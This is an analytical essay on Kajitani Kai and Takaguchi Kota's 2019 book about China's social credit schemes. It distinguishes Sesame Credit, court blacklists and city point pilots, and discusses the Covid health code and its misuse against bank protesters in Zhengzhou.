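# Kajitani Kai and Takaguchi Kota on China's social credit: Sesame Credit and the government schemes

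## How separate Chinese schemes came to be reported as one citizen score, 2014 to 2019

The social credit system is the Chinese state's name for many separate programmes that record the "trustworthiness" of people, firms and officials and reward or punish them for it. China's courts keep a public list, the defaulter blacklist, of people and firms who could obey a judgment but refuse to, and some city governments give residents points or grades for conduct. The best-known score in China, Sesame Credit, comes from a private company. Ant, the financial affiliate of the e-commerce group Alibaba, has offered it since 2015 to users of its payment app Alipay, as a number from 350 to 950. Many journalists and campaigners outside China described these schemes as a single government score that every citizen would carry. The economist Kajitani Kai and the journalist Takaguchi Kota disputed that account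 in *幸福な監視国家・中国* ("China, the Happy Surveillance State"), which NHK Publishing published in Japan in August 2019.

Kajitani, born in 1970, is a professor at Kobe University who studied at Renmin University of China in the late 1990s. His earlier books include an introduction to the Chinese economy and a study of Japan, China and the temptation to leave modernity behind. Takaguchi, six years younger, later wrote a book on China's digital controls against Covid-19 that draws on a visit to Shenzhen in February 2020, according to the Asahi Research Center's recommended reading list, *おすすめ書籍（番外編）* (2022). Their joint book has seven chapters: "Is China a Utopia or a Dystopia?", "How Chinese IT Companies Came to Control Data", "The 'Well-Mannered Society' That Has Appeared in China", "Why the Passion for Democratisation Faded", "'Public' and 'Private' in Contemporary China", "Where the Happy Surveillance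 State Is Heading" and "When Instrumental Rationality Runs Out of Control".

In a published conversation with the political theorist Uno Shigeki, *コロナ禍で問い直される「国家」と「個人」* (2020) ("State and Individual, Questioned Anew in the Covid Crisis"), Kajitani thanked Uno for commenting favourably on the book when it placed in the magazine Chuo Koron's prize for paperbacks of this kind. He said that he and Takaguchi had wanted to treat Chinese surveillance as one case of a tightening of technological control that was also under way in the West and in Japan. They did not want readers to understand it through George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, as a symbol of Cold War terror. The book also does more than debunk. Its summary in the Japanese library catalogue treats it as given that the government and large companies hold records on the whole population, and presents the book's question as why so few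 Chinese people mind.

### What the State Council asked for in 2014

Most foreign reports trace the system to one document, the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued on 14 June 2014. It set targets for the end of the decade: a basic body of credit law and standards, credit records covering the whole of society, and working mechanisms to reward those who keep trust and punish those who break it. The State Council divided the work into four fields: government, commerce, society and the courts. It called honest government the key to the whole project and ordered files on the sincerity of civil servants. The section on commerce covers mines, fireworks makers, food, medicine, taxes, prices, building contracts, public tenders and online shops. The section on society covers private individuals. The State Council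 wanted credit records for every person in the country, beginning with certain occupations, including lawyers, doctors, teachers, journalists and tour guides.

Neither this plan nor any other high-level rule on social credit mentions a social credit score, as the legal scholar Jeremy Daum points out in *Untrustworthy*. Two clauses in the plan could still suggest one. The first tells agencies to evaluate internet users' online behaviour, record their "credit rank", and blacklist people for serious misconduct online, including spreading rumours. The second orders a uniform credit code for every person and organisation. Such a code identifies a file and does not grade anyone, but it is easy to confuse with a score. In May 2015 a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, *China announces it is scoring its citizens using big data* (2015), quoted a press report that the government would give each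 of 1.3 billion citizens a score for behaviour, and that from 2020 every adult would have "such a credit code" as well as an identity card.

### The score in Western reports

Five months later, on 5 October 2015, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote in *China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans* that China was launching a comprehensive credit score. According to the passage that Techdirt quoted in *China Looks To Quell Dissent With 'Citizen Scores'*, everybody had a score between 350 and 950. According to the extract in the magazine Reason, people who reached 700 got easy access to a travel permit for Singapore, and those who reached 750 got a still more valued visa. The score range and the easier visas are both features of Sesame Credit, so Stanley had described a company's product as a tool of the state.

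Stanley had doubts almost at once. In an update on 8 October, he wrote that people were questioning his source's accuracy and that he wished he had been more explicit about his caution, given the language barrier and the scarcity of professional reporting. Techdirt, meanwhile, reported that the Chinese government had "mandated" the rating for all its connected citizens.

The fullest version came from Anna Mitchell and Larry Diamond, a student researcher and a senior fellow at Stanford University, who published *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone* on The Atlantic's website on 2 February 2018. The news site Defense One also ran it, and a journal of Taiwan's defence ministry printed a Chinese translation that June. Mitchell and Diamond begin by asking the reader to imagine a society with a government "citizen score", and say that China may look like this in a few years. Later they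 write with more certainty that the new system "will consolidate" the records of companies and government offices into a single score for each citizen. They say the system is voluntary for now and will be mandatory by 2020.

Several of Mitchell and Diamond's facts were sound. China did have a national plan that ran to 2020. The police were building a camera network, with 176 million cameras already in the country by one industry estimate and 450 million planned. Some 100,000 people had boasted online about high Sesame Credit scores. Stanley had also used that figure in 2015, but Mitchell and Diamond correctly linked it to Alibaba's app. Much of the rest was forecast, and they worded it that way, saying that a political post *could* lower a person's score and that it was *possible* a friend's post would too.

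The errors in Mitchell and Diamond's Atlantic essay come from sentences that combine two separate schemes. Sesame Credit was voluntary, and 2020 was the State Council's target date for laws and records. "Voluntary for now, mandatory by 2020" combines these facts to describe a programme that nobody in China had announced. Mitchell and Diamond also report speculation that a citizen's score might rise with purchases the regime likes, such as diapers, and fall with video games. A Sesame Credit executive had once said that the company would find a buyer of diapers more trustworthy than someone who played computer games all day, though the company later denied that purchases counted. The essay turns a company's guess about borrowers into a preference of the Communist Party. They also suggest that the score might decide who could board a train or a plane. Courts were already barring people who defied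 judgments from planes and the better trains, but they did not use a score.

A year later, Fortune (2019) still mixed the schemes together, though in a milder form. It began with the courts' "discredited list" and rightly observed that all societies punish people who shirk their debts. It then described the list as part of a broader system to monitor and control all sorts of behaviour that increasingly relied on private technology companies, and named Ant, the facial-recognition firms Megvii and SenseTime, and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek. The list and the pilots it mentioned in dozens of cities were real, but the article gave no evidence that these companies' technology decided who went on the list.

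### The specialists' corrections

Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center who lives in Beijing and edits the site China Law Translate, was already disputing this account before the Atlantic essay appeared. *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System*, published by China Digital Times on 18 January 2018, summarised his series of posts on the subject. Daum had read the social credit regulations of Shanghai, Hebei, Hubei and Zhejiang and found that they deal mainly with organisations and define credit information as information about compliance with laws and contracts. He wrote that agencies would share data but would not reduce it to one score, mainly because such a score "wouldn't be terribly useful to anyone".

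The Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers (2018), in *China's Social Credit System*, reached the same view that May from the Chinese policy documents. He proposed seeing the system as an "ecosystem of initiatives" with a similar logic, run by central ministries, local governments and private actors, and he judged it a relatively crude tool. His short summary, *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* (2018), explains that central departments ran more than a dozen blacklists, and a person was either on one or off it. Officials judged people on past conduct, mostly using digitised government records, without the artificial intelligence that reporters imagined. The only automated function he could document flagged names that appeared three or more times on departments' lists of lesser offenders. He blamed the belief in a score partly on journalists' interest in Sesame Credit, and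 considered it speculative to call Sesame Credit the blueprint for a government system.

Daum gave the most detailed explanation of the confusion in a two-part interview in November 2018, China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* He attributed much of it to the umbrella name. Officials use "social credit" for financial credit reporting, the enforcement of regulations through blacklists, and moral education in honesty, and outsiders assume that the three feed into one another. He said that reporters familiar with the three-digit credit scores of the United States also pictured a three-digit number for China. Some mistook the defaulter blacklist for the entire system and supposed that people were added to it when their score fell too low.

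Sesame Credit's own history added to the confusion. According to RADII's *Into the Black Mirror*, the central bank allowed eight companies, including Ant, to develop consumer credit systems in 2015 and intended to license them after six months. It never did, because it saw a conflict of interest in firms rating people on their use of the firms' own products, and because the ratings predicted repayment poorly. So Sesame Credit had semi-official standing for a while, and its managers talked freely about telling the world who was trustworthy. By 2018, Daum said, it was little more than a loyalty programme, "a private scheme, not a pilot for a government scheme".

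Both men still saw reasons for concern. Creemers said the Chinese government had "much more targeted and scary tools" than social credit to use against separatism and subversion, and Daum pointed to the mass detentions in Xinjiang. Daum also objected to the rule that keeps a defaulter's children out of private schools, and thought it very dangerous that operators of online chat groups had to grade their users and adjust services accordingly. The two differed on what a bad score in a city's point system could lead to. Daum had found no consequences in any city, beyond perhaps some shame, while Creemers wrote that in the coastal city of Rongcheng a poor standing could shut people out of government tenders and jobs.

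Some reporters had also seen the variety of schemes for themselves. *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory*, an article from Rongcheng that the academic mailing list MCLC circulated in April 2018, described a mix of rankings by payment companies, scores from neighbourhoods and travel bans for bad debtors, but its next paragraph still said there would be a national system by 2020. Western writers on China therefore disagreed about the citizen score, and a Japanese author in 2019 could draw on either side.

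### The debate in Japan

Japanese readers had also seen the schemes merged into one. In a column that The Japan Times translated in January 2018, Funabashi Yoichi, a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, described Sesame Credit accurately enough, then turned to the Communist Party's interest in a docile public. He wrote, for example, that anyone who criticised the government on a blog about the 1989 Tiananmen Square incident at once lost 200 points, but he did not say which score he meant. He did insist that scoring by companies differed from control by the state. He also reported a Hong Kong businessman's view that Chinese people did not much resist the system because it was convenient and their lives improved every year. Kajitani and Takaguchi set out to explain a similar lack of resistance.

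The legal philosopher Oya Takehiro, a professor at Keio University, finished *個人信用スコアの社会的意義* ("The Social Significance of Personal Credit Scores") early in 2019. The paper bases its argument on the difference between company and state. Oya argues that where nobody can tell reliable strangers from unreliable ones, everyone has to pay as if they were unreliable. Chinese libraries ask borrowers for a deposit, for example, and hospitals require money before they treat a patient. Honest people bear this burden because of the dishonest. Oya reasons that if justice means treating like cases alike, it also means treating unlike cases differently, so a score that frees a reliable person from the deposit removes an unfairness. He concludes that scoring by individual businesses can work against discrimination.

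Some people will score badly through no fault of their own, for instance because a disability keeps them from earning. Oya answers that the government has a duty to help them, but that this is no reason to forbid a business to weigh its risks. He also argues that a firm that scores people on something silly, such as their blood type, will lose out to competitors. He concedes that competition does not prevent "rational" discrimination. If past injustice has left Black Americans poorer on average, every bank has a motive to refuse them a home loan, and a ban on using race does little when lenders can infer it from a postcode. For such cases he wants public regulation and outside audits.

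All of this depends on people being able to leave. A customer who dislikes one company's score can go to a rival or do without, but nobody can leave the state so easily, and the state can use force. Once a government offers the score itself, or joins the companies' scores to its identity records, the separate judgments of businesses become a single judgment that nobody can escape. Oya holds that a society founded on the freedom and equality of citizens must not allow this. He knew that it had not happened in China, where only local governments and particular agencies ran public schemes and Alibaba's data had not been merged wholesale with the state's. He still considered the danger realistic because of the State Council's plan and the central bank's recognition of the scoring companies. The second reason is weaker than he supposed, since the bank had let the companies prepare and then refused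 them licences.

Oya called the danger "digital Leninism", a term borrowed from Sebastian Heilmann, a German political scientist who founded the Mercator Institute for China Studies. Heilmann had used it in a 2016 article, which argued that Xi Jinping was rebuilding central party control with the help of big data, with the social credit system at its core. Heilmann did not explain why he chose Lenin in particular, so Oya supplied a reason. Marx expected workers to become revolutionary by themselves, but Lenin saw that many did not, and gave the party the task of knowing what workers ought to want and acting on it for them. A score that shows people what they should do, and rewards them for doing it, anticipates their will in the same way. Oya objected to the inequality this creates between a party that knows best and citizens who must be guided.

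That objection applies more widely than Oya's conclusion does. Sesame Credit also gave its users hints for a better score, such as paying utility bills on time or helping others, and Oya had defended these as mere incentives because nobody was forced to follow them. If it is wrong to steer people towards what they ought to want, the company does wrong too, and only the user's freedom to leave makes its version tolerable. Oya does not say how much that freedom is worth when an app is as useful as Alipay. In a footnote he recommends a series on China's surveillance society that Kajitani had begun in the Japanese edition of Newsweek in December 2018, after Oya had presented his own argument in two talks. He was interested in the link Kajitani drew between the Confucian idea of heavenly principle and a government that leads its citizens towards the good.

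## How the 2019 book separates Sesame Credit, blacklists and city scores

Oya divided scoring by companies from scoring by the state. Kajitani and Takaguchi distinguish three kinds of scheme: commercial credit scores such as Sesame Credit, the courts' blacklists, and city governments' scoring pilots. The rules and totals needed to test this division come from other writers, mainly Katayama Yuki (2019), in *あなたの‘信用’、何点ですか？* ("How Many Points Is Your 'Credit'?"), which Japan's NLI Research Institute published seven months before the book.

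Katayama ends by distinguishing nearly the same three kinds of scheme. Platform companies score people on what they do online as consumers, city governments give them points for keeping the rules of daily life, and the state restricts those who defy a court. Yet Katayama opens by calling the government's part a credit rating of citizens, which the state meant to extend to the whole country by 2020. Katayama knew that Sesame Credit was separate but still treated the blacklist and the city points as parts of one state rating. Separating company schemes from state ones is therefore not enough to avoid confusion, because a court's list of debtors and a city's points for good deeds have little in common beyond the official label.

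### Sesame Credit

In slides for an October 2018 study group on information law, Oya listed the score's inputs, including a user's payment record, education and work history, assets and circle of friends. Users can see their score, but Ant does not show them how it calculates it.

Annie Lab's *Videos misleadingly link digital payment to China's social credit system* explains that the credit scores shown in a set of online videos were an optional feature of payment apps. The feature was for customers who want to buy now and pay later, and had nothing to do with the schemes that some cities ran.

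The main benefit of a high score is not having to pay deposits. Hotels normally take a deposit in case of damage or an unpaid bill, but they waive it for guests whose scores are high enough. Landlords also waived deposits, and lenders used the score to decide faster. Oya also lists library deposits, dating sites and visa applications. People with poor scores still pay deposits, as do people who never joined. That loss is mild, but Katayama feared that if such scores came to count in school admissions, marriage, hiring and house purchases, a bad one could fix a person's position for life.

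Katayama also wrote that eight firms, including Sesame Credit, had permission to rate individuals. That overstates their position, since the central bank never licensed them. Sesame Credit's score mattered because hotels, landlords and lenders accepted it. Public libraries are a partial exception because they are public bodies. When they waived deposits for high scorers, they let a company's rating decide who got a small public benefit.

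### From an unpaid judgment to a travel ban

The defaulter blacklist began because Chinese courts had trouble enforcing their judgments. Katayama cites a report on the People's Daily website that between 2008 and 2012 about 70 per cent of debtors who could pay fled, dodged or resisted instead. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court agreed with the central bank to share a list of such people, a year before the State Council issued its plan for social credit.

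A court can declare a trader a defaulter if the trader has the money to repay a loan but disobeys the court's order to do so. Credit China, the government's shared website, publishes the trader's name, age and identity number, the court's order, and how far the trader has complied. If the trader still has not paid by the court's deadline, the court restricts spending it considers unnecessary for life or work. The trader may not buy plane tickets or seats in the better classes of trains and ships, or spend money on golf, nightclubs, starred hotels or holidays. Buying, building or expensively renovating a home is also forbidden. The trader cannot rent high-grade offices, buy a car the business does not need, take out costly savings insurance or send children to expensive private schools.

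In October 2018, Stacey Vanek Smith and Cardiff Garcia of the American podcast The Indicator described this from the debtor's side. Lao Duan, a 42-year-old from Shanxi province, went online to book a high-speed train to Beijing. When he entered his name and payment, he immediately got a message that he could not complete the purchase. The radio host who introduced the story had just told listeners that China's scores take in what people buy and how they treat their neighbours, but neither had any bearing on Lao Duan's ticket.

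Katayama copied the running totals from the court's website on 5 December 2018. By the previous day, courts had published 12.61 million entries on the list, and the authorities had blocked travel by air 16.53 million times and by train 5.4 million times. The travel figures count every refusal, so the same person can be counted more than once. Groot, in *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares*, puts the number of people under such punishments at about 23 million in November 2019. One of them was Wang Sicong, the son of the billionaire who founded the Wanda property group. After he failed to repay a debt, the authorities barred him from first-class flights, high-speed trains and luxury goods. Groot adds that in some places, public screens showed debtors' faces when they were in the area, or people nearby received an alert on their phones.

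A court could not do most of this alone. Under joint punishment, many other bodies act on the court's finding, each within its own field. The State Council issued guidelines for the arrangement in June 2016, and by the end of 2018 more than 60 central ministries and agencies were sharing records through Credit China. Katayama also describes links from the central government down to provinces and some 40 cities. People do not choose to be on the blacklist, and they get off it by obeying the judgment. The punishment is severe because so many bodies respond to one entry, and some of it falls on people who owe nothing, such as the debtor's children.

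### City points and what they achieved

Local governments had the most freedom to experiment. The central bank and China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, picked 43 candidate cities and districts in 2015 and 2016. In January 2018 they named twelve of them as models: Hangzhou, Nanjing, Xiamen, Chengdu, Suzhou, Suqian, Huizhou, Wenzhou, Weihai, Weifang, Yiwu and Rongcheng. Other cities ran schemes without being named models. Each government wrote its own rules and named its own scheme, so Suzhou has osmanthus points and Fuzhou has jasmine points.

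Most of the foreign reporters went to Rongcheng. Every year the city picks high-scoring residents as "stars of integrity" and publishes their names as an example to the rest, according to *Hobbling Big Brother*. The larger city of Weihai, which administers Rongcheng, published a detailed list of point values for its own scheme, which Katayama examined. Weihai formally launched its "seashell points" in November 2018 and applied them retroactively from 1 January 2017. Every adult resident with legal capacity is enrolled automatically and starts with 1,000 points, a grade A.

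A resident caught driving drunk loses their licence for six months and pays a fine of 1,000 to 2,000 yuan. The city also deducts 50 points, which lowers the resident's score from 1,000 to 950, a B, which still counts as trustworthy. If the resident then leaves a hospital bill of under 5,000 yuan unpaid for more than 90 days after going home, the city deducts another 10 points, and the grade falls to C, the warning grade. Giving blood once adds 10 points and restores the B, and twenty hours of volunteering add 20 more, bringing the score to 970. Deductions lapse after three years and additions after five, so three years later the resident has 1,030 points, plus a small bonus for each year without a new offence.

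A resident with a clean record would reach 1,150 points and the top rating, triple A, by donating blood ten times, the most that count, and volunteering for 80 hours. The city then takes 5 to 10 per cent off the interest rate on a housing loan and waives a hospital deposit of up to 50,000 yuan. The resident can also borrow eight library books without a deposit, rent a municipal tennis court at a 20 per cent discount and visit a local island for 58 yuan. A double A rating, which starts at 1,050 points, brings smaller versions of these benefits. Katayama found thirteen such benefits and considered them rather meagre.

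The tariff has 3,411 items, of which 3,242 are deductions. Few concern the private habits that foreign writers worried about. Farming, forestry and fisheries account for 832 items, and building and property for 264. The largest deduction, 670 points, applies to managers at a geological exploration firm whom the authorities have fined for failing to give drilling workers safety training. Most items convert existing official penalties into points. Other items have a more obvious political or moral purpose. Breaches of Communist Party discipline bring deductions of 30 to 90 points, and a national award as a model of morality earns 150.

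At the end of 2018 about 90 per cent of Weihai's 2.25 million adult residents had an A or better. Residents the city knew nothing about would also have an A, so the grade was not necessarily a sign of good conduct, and the score could not do much to sort people.

The scores mattered little in other cities too. Digital Asia Hub looked at the schemes in Xiamen and Fuzhou, where residents could use their scores at hospitals and tourist sites or when paying school fees and borrowing books, and judged them far from either utopia or dystopia. In Suzhou, one of the twelve models, Taipei Times (2019) described residents who did not know they had a score. The city had a three-storey building where people could ask about their scores, but on a Monday afternoon in June it was largely empty apart from two members of staff. Daum told the newspaper that China has an interest in overstating what it can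 collect and analyse, because it wants people to believe that misconduct will be discovered. If so, a city score might deter people through its reputation, but only if they have heard of it. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, adds that official media criticised many of the city pilots and that others were never implemented.

At first, researchers had trouble telling the city schemes from the companies'. Shazeda Ahmed, who was studying them in China, told China Digital Times in February 2017 that she did not yet have a clear sense of how they differed, except that app users could see their scores instantly while residents might have to visit an office. By the end of 2018 that difference was disappearing, since people in Weihai could look up their points on a website or an app. But the schemes had diverged in what they counted and disclosed. Weihai leaves education, work history and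 family out of its score and publishes how many points each act adds or deducts, whereas Sesame Credit used education and work history and kept its formula secret.

### Whether shared data undo the distinction

Several scholars think that separating public from private schemes misses what they do together. Liang, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing a Data-Driven Society*, describe social credit as a project to combine data platforms into one surveillance infrastructure that lets the state monitor citizens, firms, organisations and governments and predict how trustworthy they are. They trace the interests that both public bodies and companies had in building it. Loubere and Brehm, in *The Global Age of Algorithm*, approach the subject from finance, writing of the "financialisation of governance", and also see public and private scoring as one structure. They criticise Western media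 for warning of an Orwellian dystopia, and single out The Economist as the most hyperbolic. A reader can therefore reject the idea of a single citizen score, as Kajitani and Takaguchi do, and still doubt that the line between company and state is the important distinction.

Loubere's *Cyber Loan Sharks, Social Credit, and New Frontiers of Digital Control* uses online lending to illustrate how the Chinese internet opened up to huge numbers of new users while the government restricted what they could do there. Within a few years China had the largest online lending market in the world. Lenders on that scale need to know which strangers keep their promises. A government that wants people to obey courts and pay fines needs much the same information, so it has reason to borrow the lenders' methods.

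Katayama's report contains good evidence that the city schemes drew on Sesame Credit. The candidate cities went to platform companies for know-how and then added their own indicators. Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, and Suqian connected their municipal platforms to Sesame Credit's. Katayama concludes that the authorities were only taking over and spreading a method that Alibaba had introduced first. The rewards also look similar, since both Sesame Credit and Weihai's points scheme exempt high scorers from library deposits. Katayama also mentions the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges every person and company to assist the state's intelligence work, and under which a company cannot promise users that their records will stay with it.

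Data reportedly also went from the courts to Ant, with Sesame Credit using the defaulter blacklist as one of its inputs. If so, a person could face three penalties for a single unpaid judgment. The court stops the debtor from flying. Ant lowers the debtor's score, so the hotel asks for a deposit again. If the debtor lives in Weihai, the city also deducts between 100 and 300 points for breaches of trust in court matters, enough to turn an A into a C or a D. The debtor would have some reason to call this one system, even if different bodies run each part.

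Even so, each scheme receives the same default as a fact that a court has already established, and each body decides for itself how to respond. A lender that reads public court records is still separate from the court. The distinction would fail if a company's guess about someone's character, drawn from friends or shopping, decided whether that person could board a train. The travel bans described by Katayama, Groot and the American podcast all began with a debt or a court order instead. The closest case to a company's judgement shaping a public decision is the library deposit, where a public body granted a favour based on a company's assessment. The connected platforms in Hangzhou and Suqian are harder to classify, because a technical link could carry information in both directions and Katayama does not say what passed through it.

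The distinction between the schemes therefore still holds, although shared data weaken it. One has to know which scheme was responsible to find out why someone could not buy a plane ticket and what that person could do about it. A debtor must pay or go back to court, while a dissatisfied Alipay user can stop using the score. But the separation gives little protection against a state that wants information, since it can ask a company for records without taking over the company's score. Liang and colleagues are more convincing about this capacity than about the project's progress. They wrote that the system was on track for full deployment on 1.4 billion citizens by 2020, which is hard to reconcile with an empty office in a model city the year before.

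In *"Surveillance Socialization" of China and the Role of Civil Society*, an academic article from the same year as the book, Kajitani (2019) wrote that governments and big companies can both control what people do by accumulating their personal information and using it to build a social architecture, a setting that steers behaviour without orders. He did not treat the line between company and state as the line between harmless and dangerous. He also doubted that citizens under Xi Jinping could keep watch on the government in return.

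## Why the authors still treat scoring as a way of governing, 2019 to 2022

In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the state enforces obedience through fear, watching people through screens and torturing the hero until he becomes loyal. Kajitani and Takaguchi rejected the comparison with China because they thought most Chinese people put up with surveillance for what they gain from it. This corrects a mistake about motives but does not make the surveillance acceptable, and people may find a system harder to restrain if they like it.

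### What people get for their data

In an April 2021 article on China's response to Covid-19, Kajitani restated the book's thesis that the Chinese government uses big data both to give citizens convenience and economic gain and to keep society stable and orderly. He calls this a "happy surveillance state" and describes it as a union of utilitarianism and paternalism. A utilitarian judges a policy by its total benefit, and so would accept cameras and payment records if they prevented more harm than they caused, including the loss of privacy. A paternalist decides on other people's behalf what is good for them. A government that combines the two decides what counts as being better off, and can justify collecting everyone's data on the ground that it will make everyone better off.

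Such a government can rely less on orders than on what the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called architecture, which can steer people without changing their minds. In a magazine series of 2002 and 2003, the Japanese critic Azuma Hiroki developed a related idea of power that works by managing the environment, as Tabata Akeo (2026) explains in *21世紀の監視社会論* ("Theories of the Surveillance Society in the 21st Century"). Azuma contrasted this kind of power with the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design, which trains inmates to discipline themselves.

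Scoring and blacklisting govern people in both hard and soft ways. When a railway's booking site refuses a debtor's payment, the debtor can't buy the ticket, whatever they think of the court. A nudge is gentler because it makes one choice easier or more obvious but leaves the others open. Sesame Credit's tips for raising a score work roughly this way, with a waived deposit as an added reward.

In his 2019 article, Kajitani argued that people accept surveillance because they put convenience and security ahead of privacy, and that one cannot draw a clear line between their acceptance of it in China and in the developed West. In 2020 he gave Uno figures from a Gallup International poll of 30 countries, taken that March as the virus spread through Europe. On average, 75 per cent of respondents would give up some of their human rights if that helped to stop the virus. The share was 93 per cent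 in Italy and 32 per cent in Japan, the lowest of all the countries polled.

Kajitani guessed that Europeans had thought of limits on movement, while Japanese respondents had pictured Chinese censorship and recoiled, so he did not conclude that the Japanese care most about rights. When Japan's government later asked shops to close and people to stay at home, few Japanese complained of losing rights. The question did not establish what respondents had in mind, but the European answers suggest that people in democracies will also give up rights when they are frightened.

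Japan also has advocates of the exchange. Tabata describes Miyata Hiroaki's proposal for a "data resonance society", which would make full use of data to suit each person's life and promote the greatest happiness. Miyata thought the pandemic was the time to move towards it, and Tabata considers the idea close to a benevolent surveillance society. Although the motives are similar in both countries, people in Japan are better protected than people in China because they can vote for another party if they regret the exchange.

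### Two versions of one diagram

Kajitani used a diagram from the book to explain to Uno what such protection consists of. The bottom layer is everyday life, where people mostly go by rules of thumb. Above it are two systems. Parliament, government and civic groups form a system of "meta-rationality", in which people can argue about what society should aim for. The other system, one of "instrumental rationality", is for finding efficient means to aims that someone has already chosen, such as safer streets or greater wealth.

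Citizens put pressure on parliament and government through public opinion, and receive laws that apply to everyone alike. Kajitani calls this civic publicness. They also supply the instrumental system with data about their habits, thoughts and desires. It sorts them into groups and returns services fitted to each person, within an architecture designed for the chosen aim. He calls this algorithmic publicness. Without noticing, people come to do what the designers consider desirable, and the range of conduct the designers can influence keeps growing.

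In the hopeful version of the diagram, civic publicness limits algorithmic publicness. Kajitani's example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. Algorithms are useful tools for the government, but the law limits what the algorithms may do. In the other version, which he titles "the swelling of government by algorithm", elections and general laws survive and give the system formal legitimacy, but algorithms and architecture take over the actual governing and become law in substance.

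A credit score could exist in either version. Suppose a lender marks an applicant down because her friends have unpaid debts. Where civic publicness works, she can find out what data the lender holds and have mistakes corrected, and under the GDPR she can often insist that a person review an automated refusal. Voters can also press parliament to ban scoring by friendship. In the other version, parliament has passed a law in favour of "trustworthy" lending and takes no further part, so "trustworthy" comes to mean whatever the formula scores highly. Landlords and employers adopt the formula too. Nobody has voted on whether friendship should count, but the applicant drops her indebted friends without being ordered to.

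The label "formal democracy" in this second diagram fits Japan or a European country better than a one-party state, so Kajitani was describing a danger for his own readers as well as a tendency in China. But the diagram overstates the role of scoring in China in 2019. Sesame Credit mainly affected deposits and Weihai's points mostly repeated official penalties, so no score had taken over the work of government.

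### The health code

In early 2020, China introduced the health code, which was closer to the diagram. It combined data from payment apps such as Alipay and WeChat Pay with phone locations, public transport records and medical information, and showed each person's risk of infection as a colour. People with a yellow or red code could not enter restaurants and many other places, and those with a red code might have to go into quarantine. The credit schemes had mostly kept companies' data separate from the state's power to exclude people, but the health code combined the two.

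A utilitarian could defend the health code well. Uno pointed out that European lockdowns confined whole cities, while China and its neighbours tracked individuals in detail, even when this intruded on their privacy. If the code was accurate, it restricted people who might be infected and let everyone else work. People in China, including Japanese people working there, had told Kajitani they felt much safer than they would in Japan. He could object that giving the government unlimited information was dangerous, but then he had to say how much was acceptable, and what to do about the extra infections if people withheld it. He admitted there was no quick answer.

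Takaguchi wrote about the same controls in *中国「コロナ封じ」の虚実* ("The Truth and Fiction of China's 'Covid Containment'", 2021). According to the Asahi Research Center's review, he dates their foundations to 2014. The government had begun issuing identity cards with chips in 2004, and by 2014 everyone aged 16 or over had one because the older kind had gone out of use. Full 4G mobile service started at the end of 2014. The health code relied on smartphones, fast connections and cards that could identify anyone. Takaguchi also observes that companies had built software to analyse their customers and online discussion, and that the government could adapt it slightly to monitor opinion, even if the companies had not intended that use.

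Takaguchi asked whether readers would prefer a society that protects free speech and so reacts late to false health information, or one like China, where accurate health advice is a by-product of a dictatorship's censorship. He wanted neither, and wondered whether any country could have the advantages of both. Kajitani's remarks to Uno suggest Taiwan as a candidate. Its government distributed masks quickly because it could link them to individual records. Kajitani thought that people in Taiwan and South Korea, who had won democracy from military dictatorships, would not let their governments misuse such data.

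Kajitani's 2021 article also describes the people who suffered as China brought the outbreak under control. In the first weeks, many Chinese people went online to criticise officials in Wuhan for concealing the outbreak. The authorities punished the doctor Li Wenliang for "spreading rumours" and detained the citizen journalists Chen Qiushi and Fang Bin. Public criticism faded as the controls began to work. Wang Hui, a leading intellectual of China's "New Left", praised the campaign as a "people's war" in the tradition of Mao Zedong.

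Kajitani found this dishonest, because the government gave hardly any direct support to people who lost their income. Official urban unemployment reached 6.2 per cent in February 2020, but he cited an estimate that the true rate in March was about 20 per cent, or 70 to 80 million people, more than 70 per cent of them rural migrants. A large total benefit can hide such losses, and he subtitled his article "Beyond Utilitarianism".

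He had told Uno that he could not approve of China's surveillance society, but that vague unease was not a sufficient objection. He found a better one in Uno's book on democracy and American pragmatism, the tradition that tests beliefs in practice. People who act freely come into conflict, suffer for their mistakes and learn from them. If an algorithm works out the best action and everyone follows it, they have little chance to learn this way.

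Uno concluded from this that a society in which many small groups try different things has alternatives ready when one policy fails. He asked how China would change direction without bloodshed if Xi's policies failed. Kajitani replied that Chinese businesses experiment constantly, especially in Shenzhen, but he was pessimistic about politics under the present government.

### Red codes in Zhengzhou

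In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used the health code for a purpose unrelated to health. Several small rural banks in the province had closed their online services in April, and customers could not withdraw their savings. Some travelled to the city to protest. Their codes were green when they arrived but turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station, according to *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022).

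The city's discipline inspectors reported on 22 June that 1,317 customers had received red codes. Of these, 446 had already reached Henan and scanned a venue code, and the other 871 were outside the province, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, who ran the "social governance" department of the city's epidemic command centre, made the decision and had two officials and a deputy manager of a data company, Zhengzhou Big Data Development, carry it out. Feng lost all party and government posts, Zhang was demoted and received a serious warning, and the other three received demerits. Phoebe Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that police removed the customers who had come to protest and sent them home.

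Some depositors did not find the investigation convincing. A woman living in Zhengzhou told the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone that her code and those of four relatives on her household registration turned red on 14 June, and that all five turned green again the same day, after heavy press coverage. About three weeks later more depositors found their codes red. Many said their codes turned green as soon as they rang the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), though a call could not have changed whether they were infected. The political scientist Patricia Thornton thought the affair confirmed suspicions that local authorities could use Covid tracking against dissent.

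The Zhengzhou case supports Kajitani's fear of architecture, though it does not quite fit his diagram. The algorithm had not flagged these people as a risk. Five people overrode it, and their decision then took effect at every station gate and shop entrance that relied on the code. Officials who wanted to prevent a protest could make equally good use of the system that had made Kajitani's acquaintances feel safe.

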